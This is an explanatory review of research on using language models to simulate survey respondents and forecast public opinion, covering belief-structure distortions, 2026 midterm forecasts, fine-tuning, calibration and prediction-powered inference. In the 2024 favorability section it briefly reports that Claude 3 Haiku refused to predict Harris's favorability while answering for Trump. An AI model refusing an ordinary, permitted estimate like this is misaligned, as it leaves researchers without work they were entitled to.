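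Political scientists have known since the 1960s that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that mainly those who follow politics closely have consistent ideologies. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured how far simulated Americans depart from this pattern, using three models and three surveys. Compared with real people's answers, the simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation.

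OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model in the test, had the most extreme results. But it answered all of a persona's questions in one request, while the other models answered them separately. This may have made its answers more consistent, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are worse. Even after the other two models' answers were adjusted to match the real toplines, their correlations between issues were about 1.5 and 2.4 times too high on one of the surveys.

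Simulated people's beliefs can have too little variety and too much structure at the same time. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) uses choices between pairs of policy proposals by 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. Three families of open models chose between the same pairs while simulating these people. The researchers placed the real and simulated people on a map where those with similar preferences are close together. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was between 0.4% and 10.5% of that of the real people's.

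One version of Qwen 3 shows how this can exaggerate political division. Its simulated Chileans on the left and right were 59% as far apart on the map as the real ones, but the variance of all positions was only 6% of the human figure, or about a quarter of the human standard deviation. Relative to the overall spread of positions, the left and right were therefore more than twice as far apart as in reality.

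The political pattern also depended heavily on the prompt. The personas included each person's position on a numerical left–right scale without labeling the ends. Adding labels changed 28% of this model's choices for Chile. Before the change, the proposals that divided its simulated left and right tended to divide them in the opposite direction from real Chileans (a correlation of −0.44). Afterwards, the direction tended to be correct (0.41). Yet agreement with individuals rose by only about 4 percentage points, and the simulated preferences remained far too similar to one another.

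### Can richer profiles repair the structure?

These studies of belief structure used fairly short personas, so they don't rule out a benefit from richer data. The revised Park paper offers the best evidence of such a benefit. It measures eight distortions in the simulated sample, including compressed variance, answers that are too strongly correlated, and attitudes that collapse onto one dimension. Interviews and survey answers together closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic twins and real people. Training an open model on other participants' profiles and their answers to the target questions raised the figure to 69.3%, but this method requires real answers to the questions that a simulated survey is supposed to replace.

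The Dutch study is less encouraging. Jia and colleagues sorted the real respondents into groups with similar answers, did the same for the twins, and compared the groupings on an index where 1 means identical and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the main test, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and profile scored about 0, and the best scored 0.133. A company using such twins could therefore get a roughly correct distribution of answers to each question and still identify customer segments that don't exist.

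Making the answers more random is an easier way to weaken the correlations between issues, but it also makes each simulated person unreliable. Bang and colleagues used a survey in which most people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. When they raised Qwen's temperature, gave it invented life stories or told it to avoid party stereotypes, its simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as the real ones. A researcher who used them to track opinion over those ten days would see about twice as much change as occurred.

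Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona stable, randomly drawn traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and issues on which the persona departs from the party line. Personas with less interest in politics departed from it on more issues. The researchers then made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the results to match real toplines and party figures. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, this one reproduced the correlations between opinions best in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. Its error was still larger than the difference between two samples of real people, and the improvement was only partial for GPT-6.1 Sol.

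The added traits are invented, so these personas can't predict what any particular person thinks. But they make the simulated public more varied in a realistic way without more data on individuals. The method takes its overall and party-level results from a real survey, so it can't replace that survey. It can help someone who already knows how opinion divides on each question and wants to know how the answers combine.

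## Forecasts made before the answer was known

Most tests so far compared a model with a survey or an election that was over before the model's training ended, so the answers may have leaked into its training data. A model that scores well on an old poll may have inferred the figure from how each party tends to feel, or it may have reproduced the figure from a headline. Researchers can tell which only by asking a question that has no published answer.

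Researchers can look for leakage by asking a model for the result directly, as Neruda and colleagues did for the Czech election. This shows what the model can recall, but not how much its memory influenced the simulation. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) tested Llama 3 and GPT-4o on the 2017 German election. Without extra training on survey data, the models' predictions differed from the real result, so the models were probably not repeating it from memory. The paper still could not rule out that memory helped indirectly, and it recommends testing on elections held after a model's training ended.

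A model's published knowledge cutoff doesn't reliably show whether the model could have learned an answer during training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper about a physics exam, explains that the cutoff usually applies only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Companies may use newer material in later stages, so a model could have been trained on an answer published at any time before its release. Rewording the question doesn't reliably solve this problem. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews evidence that paraphrased and translated test questions also inflate scores. It cites audits that found leakage levels of 1% to 45% in popular question-answering benchmarks.

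The surest way to prevent a model from having read the answer is to record its estimates before the answer exists, for example before an election is held. This also prevents researchers from trying many prompts and reporting the one that came closest. The model can still draw on polls published before its forecast, as a human forecaster would, so the fair comparison is with the polls available on the day of the forecast.

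The study of the 2024 European Parliament elections predicted votes in advance and did poorly, but it used GPT-4 Turbo. Researchers were able to test a much newer model on the US midterms of November 2026.

### Verasight's Senate forecasts

Verasight forecast 14 competitive US Senate races. Its researchers began with a population table of 21 million cells, each representing people with a particular combination of traits. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. They then drew 1,000 personas per state and had GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimate how likely each one was to vote each way. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

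| | Simulated samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error after removing the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the two above it, because the square of the root mean square error equals the square of the average lean plus the square of the typical error that remains. For the simulation, 8.3² is about 5.7² + 6.0². The simulation's larger lean accounts for about two-thirds of its disadvantage in squared error, and errors that differed from state to state account for the rest.

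Turnout may explain much of the simulation's Republican lean. Morris, who also worked on the Verasight test, reports that people who voted in 2026 had favored Kamala Harris by about 5 points in 2024, an election Donald Trump won by 1.5. A population table adjusted to the 2024 result therefore describes a more Republican electorate than the one that voted in 2026. Morris cites the Voter Poll, a large survey of the 2026 electorate, in which Harris voters backed Democrats by 97% to 2% and Trump voters backed Republicans by 91% to 7%. At those rates, the change in who voted adds nearly 6 points to the Democratic margin, about the size of the lean. This inference rests on national figures and holds only if the simulation didn't already account for the change in turnout. If it is correct, much of the lean came from the human data used to build the personas rather than from GPT-6 Sol.

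The same human data also helped the simulation. Because the table matched the 2024 results, the personas in a Republican state were mostly Republican before the model answered anything. The 2024 vote count therefore partly explains the nine correct winners. A tougher test would also compare the simulation with a simple forecast that shifts each state's last result by the national change in the polls.

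Fourteen races are too few to measure the difference precisely. If errors were unrelated across races, chance alone would make the simulation's 8.3 uncertain by about 1.6 points and the polls' 6.4 by about 1.2. Both methods probably missed in many of the same races, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. But all the races took place on one day, in one national political climate. A difference of one correct winner also means very little. Verasight used preliminary returns from November 5, two days after the election, so later counts could change the figures slightly.

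Verasight could not adjust the forecasts after freezing them, but it sells surveys of real people, and a company that sells simulated polls might have designed a better simulation. On the other hand, the polls did not set a high standard of accuracy in 2026. Morris found that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, while the typical miss since 1998, in either direction, was about 2.8.

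Some individual pollsters did much better than the averages. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five organizations' final polls in six toss-up Senate races. Their average errors ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8.3, because the polls came later than Verasight's frozen forecasts and a plain average gives large misses less weight.

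### A simulated poll of the House vote

In *Polling Without People*, political scientists at the universities of Amsterdam and Oxford simulated a pre-election poll for the House races in the same midterms (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026). They tried to make their personas answer as people do by basing the design on research into the mental steps survey respondents go through, such as recalling relevant facts and forming a judgment. The personas had invented biographies and memories of important events, and some also received news. They answered questions about turnout and candidate choice in stages. The researchers then used a statistical model and population data to turn one week of answers into national and district estimates.

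The simulation put Democrats 18.7 points ahead nationally, 10 points more than the polling average of 8.7. Jonaitis and colleagues list leftward bias among the method's persistent problems. But according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026), Democrats led the actual vote by 13.5 points with more than 116 million votes counted, so the simulation was 5.2 points too high and the polling average 4.8 points too low. If the lead ends at about 14, as Morris expects, the simulation will turn out slightly closer than the polls.

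The simulation erred by about as much as the polls but in the opposite direction. The national margin in one election isn't enough to tell which method is better or whether the simulation would err this way again.

The study's enriched personas were more Democratic than those with only demographic traits, which moved the estimate in the direction that polls at the time suggested. The researchers randomly assigned some personas to form their judgments from news and others to retrieve an existing opinion without seeing any news. The personas that used news gave Democrats a larger margin, although the difference was very uncertain. Since the enrichment changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

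The two simulations of the 2026 midterms leaned in opposite directions by similar amounts, so a fixed liberal bias in language models can't explain both results on its own. Verasight tied its personas to the 2024 vote, which may have reduced a leftward lean that the Amsterdam design did not correct. This is an inference, since the projects also used different prompts and covered different races.

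### Candidate favorability in 2024

Both midterm forecasts used simulated respondents. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) instead examines direct estimates, which an earlier project collected almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. The project asked models what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favorable or unfavorable opinion of a candidate. It recorded the answers before the exit polls existed, so the results could not have influenced them.

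Parikh and colleagues compared the answers with five national polls, drawn at random from an archive and conducted between late July and late October. All nine model versions they could score overestimated the share of people who viewed Harris favorably. The median estimate was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o estimated well above 80%, while the polls showed a nearly even split.

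Estimates for Trump were closer. They were typically 5 to 8 points below two of the polls and above the other three, by as much as 10 to 15 points in one case. The models agreed much more about Trump than about Harris. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained a decade of coverage of Trump, while Harris had become the candidate only a few months earlier. This resembles the pattern in the tests against polls, where models did best on familiar questions.

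Models that could search the web changed their answers more often but made the same error of leaning towards Harris. Other models repeated the same figures for days, and GPT-4o's estimate for Trump never changed. Such estimates can be roughly right on average without reflecting any change in opinion.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of forecasting. The prompt asked about people who would vote, but some of the benchmark polls covered all adults or all registered voters. That mismatch could explain an error of a few points, but not one of thirty. Several models gave no usable percentages, and Claude 3 Haiku refused to make a prediction for Harris but made one for Trump. The nine remaining models may not be typical. The models are also old now, and the researchers analyzed one simple prompt without trying to improve it.

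Gong and colleagues found that direct estimates were usually more accurate than role-played answers. The Harris result shows that direct estimates can still be badly wrong, even for the topline of a question pollsters ask constantly.

### Group gaps that were too small

Verasight compared its simulated groups with the Voter Poll, to which it contributes data. The correlation between the simulated and real figures was 0.79, so the model mostly got the direction of the differences right. But the differences were too small, an error that correlation doesn't detect. For example, if the Democratic lead in four groups is −60, −20, 20 and 60 points, and a simulation gives −30, −10, 10 and 30, the correlation is 1 even though every gap is half its real size.

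Smith reports that Pew found the opposite error, with its twins tending to exaggerate group differences. One likely reason for the conflict is the form of the answers. Verasight asked for probabilities, and a model that is unsure about a persona can give probabilities closer to 50%. If it moves every probability a fifth of the way towards an even split, support of 95% in one party and 5% in the other becomes 86% and 14%, and the gap shrinks from 90 points to 72. Choosing only the most likely answer can instead widen a gap, which would explain Pew's result if its twins each chose a single answer.

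The type of question may also matter. Vote choice divides the parties almost completely, so estimates have far more room to understate the gap than to exaggerate it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Morris and colleagues found the same error on questions that were mostly about issues. Their June 2026 test of THESEUS also asked for probabilities, on 16 questions, and the estimates for party groups were again too close to an even split.

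THESEUS may have had another problem, largely unrelated to the language model. Its simulated people came from census records, which contain no political information, so the researchers used separate statistical models to predict each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographics and location. If they drew these traits independently, the sample would contain too many Democrats with conservative views and too many Republicans who had voted for Harris. A language model that followed these profiles faithfully would make the parties look too similar.

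Morris and colleagues find it paradoxical that THESEUS did not have this problem with Black people, young people and college graduates, who also lean heavily one way. Mixed profiles could explain the difference, because race, age and education came directly from the census and only the political traits were predicted. This explanation is an inference, and it may not apply to the Senate test, which used a different population table.

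The Senate forecasts were least accurate for young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. It is hard to predict someone's vote from a profile without a party or a past vote, so a model that avoids confident guesses will probably predict a split near 50/50. The real voters in these groups may still have favored one party. People who had skipped the 2024 election backed Democrats by 71% to 25%, according to the Voter Poll figures that Morris cites, so predicting an even split would miss their margin by 46 points. Predictions near 50/50 would make the groups look more alike, but it is unknown whether they caused most of the error in the Senate test.

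Answer format is the best-supported explanation of the conflict with Pew, because both of Verasight's 2026 tests used probabilities and produced gaps that were too small. The evidence is still indirect, since one team ran both tests with related methods. A simple experiment could settle this by having the same twins answer the same questions twice, once with probabilities and once with a single choice.

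### Why new issues are harder

Verasight calls elections arguably a best case for simulated samples, and Morris and Leff expect the models' training text to contain more about politics and elections than about everyday habits. Morris and colleagues report that in the THESEUS test, party, ideology and past vote accounted for more than 95% of the variation in both presidential approval and House vote intention.

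Most other questions offer fewer clues. Morris and colleagues report an average error of 14.5 points per answer option on questions that pollsters and market researchers had submitted. On an unfamiliar question about housing and zoning rules in their first test, the model got the leading position wrong and produced almost no "don't know" answers. Respondents who have never thought about an issue often say they don't know, so a model that always picks a side will overstate how settled opinion is.

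Public opinion about events after a model's training ended is even harder to estimate. THESEUS made its largest error on a question about how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela in January 2026. The question described the strike but not how closely Americans had followed the news. Adding news summaries to the prompts backfired because the personas treated the summaries' account of national opinion as an instruction for how to answer, which made their answers too similar.

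Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, argues that surveys measure attitudes on issues well but can't predict turnout precisely, partly because people report what they hope to do rather than what they will do. Issue polls mostly avoid this problem, and party loyalty helps simulated samples much less on issues than in elections. Real polls therefore probably have a larger advantage over simulated samples on new issues than they had in the Senate races.

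Along with the Senate forecasts, Verasight simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, whose results were still unpublished in November. Once the results are published, researchers can compare the simulated answers with responses that GPT-6 Sol could not have had access to.

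## Correcting model estimates with human answers

Researchers can use human answers to reduce a model's errors as well as measure them. They can train the model on past survey results, adjust the percentages it produces, or survey some people and use the model to make that survey more precise. Only the last method gives a trustworthy margin of error.

### Training a model on survey results

Preference tuning tends to make answers too uniform because it rewards one highly rated answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can instead reward the model for matching the whole distribution of opinion. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) assembled the SubPOP dataset for this purpose in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. It has 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, each with answers from 22 groups, and 133 test questions from the General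 Social Survey.

Each training prompt names a group and asks a question. The researchers read the model's token probabilities for the answer options and adjust the model to bring them closer to the group's real shares. They measure the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is the share of people who choose an option and q is the model's probability for it:

KL = sum over the options of p × ln(p / q)

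If a group splits 60/40, a model that puts 95% on the majority answer has a divergence of 0.56, and one that puts 50% on each answer has a divergence of 0.02. The divergence is zero only if the model predicts exactly 60/40. The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that people do give approaches zero, so a model that always chooses the majority answer scores very badly in this kind of training.

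Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four open base models and tested them on the General Social Survey and on Pew questions about topics outside the training data. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance for the largest model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
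| A fresh sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The paper reports error reductions of 32% to 46% on the Pew questions, although its published averages give 32% to 40%. This is a large improvement, but the remaining error of 9.4 points is still large. A random sample of about 18 people would have the same average error on an evenly split yes/no question.

The gains were similar across groups. In each of the 22 groups, fine-tuning the smallest model, Llama 2 7B, closed 38% to 54% of the gap between the original model and a fresh sample of real respondents. The distance fell from 0.196 to 0.105 for Republicans and from 0.172 to 0.099 for Democrats, making the estimates almost equally accurate for the two parties. Estimates for age groups improved about as much as those for other groups, even though the training data had no breakdown by age.

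Some of the improvement from fine-tuning could come from the model learning how Americans in general answer surveys, rather than how each group answers. To test this, Suh and colleagues named one education group in the prompt and compared the model's output with the answers of another. The fine-tuned model's error was larger when the two groups' education levels were further apart, as expected if the model uses the group's name. The original model showed no such pattern.

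More training data would improve the estimates, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set. The researchers extrapolate that 25 times as much data, or roughly 80,000 questions, would reduce Mistral 7B's distance from public opinion from 0.096 to about 0.07. That would still be more than twice the distance for a fresh sample of real people. The paper also leaves open whether such a model can follow changes in opinion or describe people who belong to two groups at once.

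In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same loss to train seven open models on national results from the World Values Survey, covering 46 countries and about 150 questions. The table gives the results for one of the models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

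| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African countries left out of training, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| African countries left out of training, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 |

Answers to new questions were harder to estimate than answers from new countries. For a "familiar" question, the model has already trained on the answers of 46 other countries, and those answers alone are a good guide to a 47th. Wang's regional averages also relied on this similarity between countries, without a language model. The scores on new questions are the relevant ones for someone who wants to avoid running a survey.

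Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. Averaged over the seven models, about three-quarters of the gain from fine-tuning remained, so most of what the models had learned was how people tend to answer these surveys anywhere. The predictions still differed less between countries than real answers do. Shuffling the answer options reduced the Llama model's improvement by about a fifth, so fine-tuning had not fully removed its dependence on option order. The researchers advise against relying on such simulations yet, with or without fine-tuning.

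### Adjusting the percentages afterwards

Calibration adjusts a model's output, so it doesn't require access to the model's weights, as fine-tuning does. Companies rarely give that access for their best models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam et al., 2025) uses a regression to convert the share a model assigns to an answer into a prediction of the share of people who would choose it.

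The researchers give the example of a question about trust in doctors and nurses with four options. The model's distribution is 60/20/20/0 and the public's is 25/50/10/15. They break this into four training pairs: 60 should become 25, 20 should become 50, 20 should become 10, and 0 should become 15. They collect such pairs over many questions and groups, fit the regression, apply it to new questions, and rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

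The example also shows a limit of the method. The model gives two options 20% each, but their real shares are 50% and 10%. A regression whose only input is the model's share has to give both the same corrected value. It can correct for the model's high figures usually being too high and its zeros too low, but it can't identify which of two options with the same model share is more popular.

Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, using several ways of obtaining a distribution. They scored the match with human answers from 0 to 100, using a measure based on the Wasserstein distance. Calibration improved the match in 94.8% of the 270 combinations. It helped most when the distribution came from five repeated answers, the method that produces the least varied answers. For the five main models with a group named in the prompt, calibration raised the average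 score from 64.0 to 84.7 with that method, and from 81.1 to 86.2 when the model stated percentages.

Some of this success may depend very little on the model's estimates. On the World Values Survey questions, with no group in the prompt, nine of the fifteen combinations of model and method had exactly the same score after calibration, 80.3. Most likely, the regression returned the same constant for every option regardless of the model's figures, and rescaling turned this into an equal split. Most of these combinations had scored far below 80.3 before calibration, so replacing their output with an equal split counted as a large improvement. Anyone who calibrates a model should therefore report how an equal split scores on the same questions. Kambhatla and colleagues also warn that treating each option separately may smooth the distributions too much.

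They found that between one and ten full examples were usually enough. A full example is the complete opinion distribution of one group on one question, so measuring it may take hundreds of interviews. If the main lesson is to flatten the model's figures, it makes sense that so few examples are enough to learn it.

Calibration tends to harm estimates that were already good. When models stated percentages and the prompt named no group, the average score across the five models rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. The score improved for 68% to 78% of demographic groups, depending on the survey, but with only four to six test examples per group, few of these changes were statistically significant. A correction learned from an old survey can also go out of date as opinion shifts.

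### Combining predictions with a human sample

Even after fine-tuning or calibration, the final estimate for a new question still comes from the model alone, and its error is unknown. Prediction-powered inference also asks some people the new question and uses their answers to measure and correct that error. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces this approach to survey statistics of the 1980s and 1990s, which combined human samples with a statistical model's predictions.

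The method needs a large file that describes people in the population but doesn't contain their answers, such as census records. It also needs a smaller sample of people who have answered the question. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is then:

Estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (answer − prediction) in the human sample

Suppose the average prediction in the file is 70% support. The model predicted 69% support among 500 respondents, but only 58% of them said yes. The model was 11 points too high for these people, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 11, or 59%. This correction removes a constant error of any size. It also removes errors that vary between people, as long as the sample contains those people in the right proportions.

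The benefit lies in precision. With N people in the file and n respondents, the variance of the estimate is:

Variance = Var(prediction) / N + Var(answer − prediction) / n

The first term almost disappears when the file is very large. This leaves the variance of the model's errors in place of the variance of the answers, so the method helps if the errors vary less than the answers do.

They may not, if the model is weak. The solution is to multiply every prediction by a weight w, in the file and in the sample alike. Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers, s that of the predictions, and ρ the correlation between them. The variance of the errors is then:

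Var(answer − w × prediction) = σ² − 2wρσs + w²s²

This is smallest when w = ρσ / s, and at that weight it equals σ²(1 − ρ²). The variance of the estimate has fallen by the factor 1 − ρ², which is as good as having n / (1 − ρ²) respondents. For a survey of 500 people:

| Correlation (ρ) | Variance compared with the survey alone | 500 respondents are worth | Margin of error at 50% support |
|---|---|---|---|
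| 0 | 100% | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 0.2 | 96% | 521 | 4.3 points |
| 0.4 | 84% | 595 | 4.0 points |
| 0.6 | 64% | 781 | 3.5 points |
| 0.8 | 36% | 1,389 | 2.6 points |

The gain in precision depends on the square of the correlation, so weak predictions add very little. The digital twins in the "Funhouse Mirrors" study had an average correlation of about 0.2 with their human counterparts, which would be equivalent to adding 21 people to the 500. Without the weight, predictions with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce precision. If they varied as much as the human answers, the variance would rise by 60%, and the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 312 respondents.

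The size of the simulated sample matters less. The 781 in the table is the most that any number of predictions can give, and 5,000 predictions give 743. The limit exists because the model's errors still have to be measured on 500 people.

### How much precision models add

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) measured the gain on 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from a 2017 government survey. The large file was the American Community Survey, which has more than three million records per year. The predictions could use only traits that appear in both sources, such as age, race, education, occupation and income.

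| Source of the predictions | Gain on opinion questions | Gain on health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program trained on earlier years | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Conventional program trained on the same year's survey | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The gains measure how much the effective sample size increases when estimating an average. The 2022 General Social Survey had 3,544 respondents, so the best language model added as much precision as about 100 more interviews would have, and the program trained on earlier years added as much as about 270 would have. The language model's gain of 2.8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, close to the twins' correlation.

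The gains varied widely between questions. The conventional programs added more than 20% on home ownership and the legalization of marijuana, but little on many social and political attitudes, which depend only weakly on demographic traits. Profiles that included party affiliation would probably do better on politics, but census records don't contain it. The gains were also usually smaller for differences between groups after adjustment for other traits, so a model can make the overall estimate more precise without doing the same to any great extent for the gap between groups.

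One advantage of language models is that they need no earlier answers to the same question. On self-rated health, the correlation between GPT-5-mini's predictions and people's answers was 0.443, about what a conventional program achieved after training on 1,000 respondents. The program reached 0.33 with 100 training respondents and 0.49 with 5,000. But surveys have included this question for decades, and the answers depend heavily on age and income. The result therefore doesn't show that a language model would match a program trained on 1,000 respondents if nobody had asked the question before.

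### Why the human sample has to be sound

The correction measures the model's error only among the people who answered the survey, so any difference between them and the people who didn't answer carries over into the estimate. Wei and Zhu state that the survey and the large file must represent the same population, and that the method doesn't correct non-response bias that the survey's weights have missed.

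Suppose that 55% of the population supports a policy, but supporters are more willing to take surveys, so 60% of respondents support it. The survey alone overestimates support by 5 points. If willingness to respond depends only on a person's opinion, the combined estimate with the best weight removes a share ρ² of that bias. The estimate is 59.8% at a correlation of ρ = 0.2 and 58.2% at ρ = 0.6. In both cases the margin of error shrinks even though most of the bias remains. Bogus answers from people who click through opt-in surveys would cause the same problem, because the method treats every human answer as correct.

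The model must also not have been trained on the answers used to correct it. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on the 500 respondents and then measures its errors on the same 500, the errors will look smaller than they are for other people. Researchers usually solve this by splitting the sample into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others.

Corrections are hard to measure for small groups. Correcting an estimate for Black Republicans requires answers from Black Republicans, and a sample of 500 people may include only a handful. Using the correction for all Republicans would assume that the model is equally wrong about both groups, and the tests on uncommon groups provide little support for that assumption.

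### Reading opinions from social media

A model can also work with opinions that people have already expressed. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2025; final version in *Royal Society Open Science*, 2026), Cerina and Duch estimated state results of the 2020 US presidential election from Twitter accounts. They had a language model fill in a questionnaire on behalf of the real people who held the accounts.

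The researchers collected posts that mentioned Biden or Trump, about 3 million from 490,000 users according to an earlier version of the paper, also called *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2023). In the main test, GPT-3.5 Turbo read the profile and ten posts of each of about 4,500 users, then chose the user's likely age group, sex, ethnicity, income, education, past vote and current voting intention.

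Twitter users are not a representative sample of voters, so the next step reweights them. A statistical model estimates how each type of person votes in each state. The researchers apply these estimates to a table of 117,844 population types, weight the results by the number of people in each type, and add them up. Pollsters have long used this technique, called multilevel regression and poststratification, with unrepresentative samples.

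Reweighting by traits can't fix a sample in which Democrats post more than Republicans of the same age, education and income. Cerina and Duch therefore add a correction that shifts the odds of each vote to match its national share. If 65% of the labeled accounts favor the Democrat but the true national figure is 52%, the correction multiplies everyone's odds of voting Democratic by 0.58, so a group that splits evenly on Twitter becomes 37% Democratic. Nobody knows the true figure before an election, so Cerina and Duch used FiveThirtyEight's national polling averages instead. Conventional polls therefore largely set the overall level of support, and the accounts mainly help to show how it varies between states and types of people.

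| Source of the 2020 state estimates | Root mean square error in the margin |
|---|---|
| About 4,500 accounts, ten posts each, labeled by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 points |
| About 30,000 accounts, at least five posts each, labeled by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 points |
| About 4,300 accounts labeled by paid workers | 11 points |
| American National Election Studies, same statistical method | 3 points |
| FiveThirtyEight | 5 points |
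| Each state's 2016 result plus the national change | 3 points |

The best social-media estimate came close to FiveThirtyEight's, but the last row shows how much accuracy can come from past results. The simple rule in that row has an unfair advantage because it uses the true national change, which was unknown before the election, but the statistical model behind the Twitter estimates also included each state's earlier results. A better test is whether the accounts reveal which states moved more than others. They explained 22% of the differences between states in how much the Democratic vote changed, compared with 62% for FiveThirtyEight. The 90% intervals for the margin contained the actual result in only 65% of states.

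The labels also have errors. The researchers calculated that, in a sample of 1,000 accounts, replacing a human rater with GPT-3.5 Turbo would move a net 590 people into the income group above $100,000. Nobody knew the users' real incomes, so the human raters may have been wrong too, but reweighting by income can't work well if the labels are this uncertain.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ran to September 2021, so knowledge of the 2020 election result might have influenced its guesses about how people voted. Cerina and Duch think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the model labeled each account separately. Their live test in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (2024) is a better answer, because they published its estimates three weeks before that election. They found the estimates broadly in line with other polls. *PoSSUM* (2025) describes the procedure, which also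 lets the model interpret images. Agreement with other polls is weaker evidence than agreement with the result, particularly for a method whose 2020 version took its national figures from polls.

### When each remedy is worth its cost

Prediction-powered inference costs little for anyone already running a good survey. Cerina and Duch (2023) estimate that a telephone interview costs $5 to $25. At that price, the 21 extra respondents from a correlation of 0.2 are worth about $100 to $500, and the 281 from a correlation of 0.6 are worth about $1,400 to $7,000. At one cent each, 5,000 predictions would cost $50. The gain at 0.2 barely covers an analyst's time on a single survey, but it might be worthwhile on a large survey with many questions. A conventional program is the better source of predictions when earlier answers to the same question exist. A language model is worth trying on new questions,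 and the first hundred or so interviews will give a rough idea of whether its predictions correlate strongly enough with people's answers to be useful.

Fine-tuning makes sense for an organization that already has thousands of survey results and needs rough estimates for many questions it will never ask. Suh and colleagues envision uses such as testing a questionnaire or deciding which groups to survey more heavily, where an error of 9 points is tolerable. Fine-tuning is harder to justify for a single question, since a few dozen well-chosen respondents could give a comparable estimate.

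Calibration is the cheapest remedy if the necessary surveys already exist, and it suits models that give overconfident answers. It adds little to a model that already produces sensible percentages, and it can worsen the estimates for some groups.

In the social-media method, labeling an account with GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about one cent. The posts cost nothing because the researchers collected them in 2020, when access to Twitter's data was free. By 2024, the data for a poll of about 1,000 users cost around $200. The method is still far cheaper than interviews, but it works only on subjects that people post about, and it needs a reliable national figure from another source. It is therefore best for estimating how opinion varies between places when good national polls exist but state polls are scarce.

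## Models compared with people guessing what others think

Polls have been the standard of accuracy so far. But without a chatbot, someone who wants to know what most people think about immigration would often guess rather than look up a poll. Human guesses are therefore a second standard for models, and a less demanding one, because people systematically misjudge one another's opinions.

### How people misjudge opinion

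Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what others privately think. In a study by Prentice and Miller (1993), university students often believed that campus drinking bothered them more than it bothered their peers. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) uses the study as a test case and notes that the attitudes students attributed to their peers also varied less than students' ratings of themselves. Human guesses can thus have the wrong average and too little variety, as simulated samples can.

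A survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries asked whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed that only 43% were (results published in 2024, cited by Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*). Americans make similar errors about climate policy, according to survey data reanalysed in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026). About 80% supported building renewable energy on public land, but the average guess was about 36 points too low. Both Democrats and Republicans underestimated support.

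People who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. This is called the false-consensus effect. Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that about 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused guessed that about 33% would.

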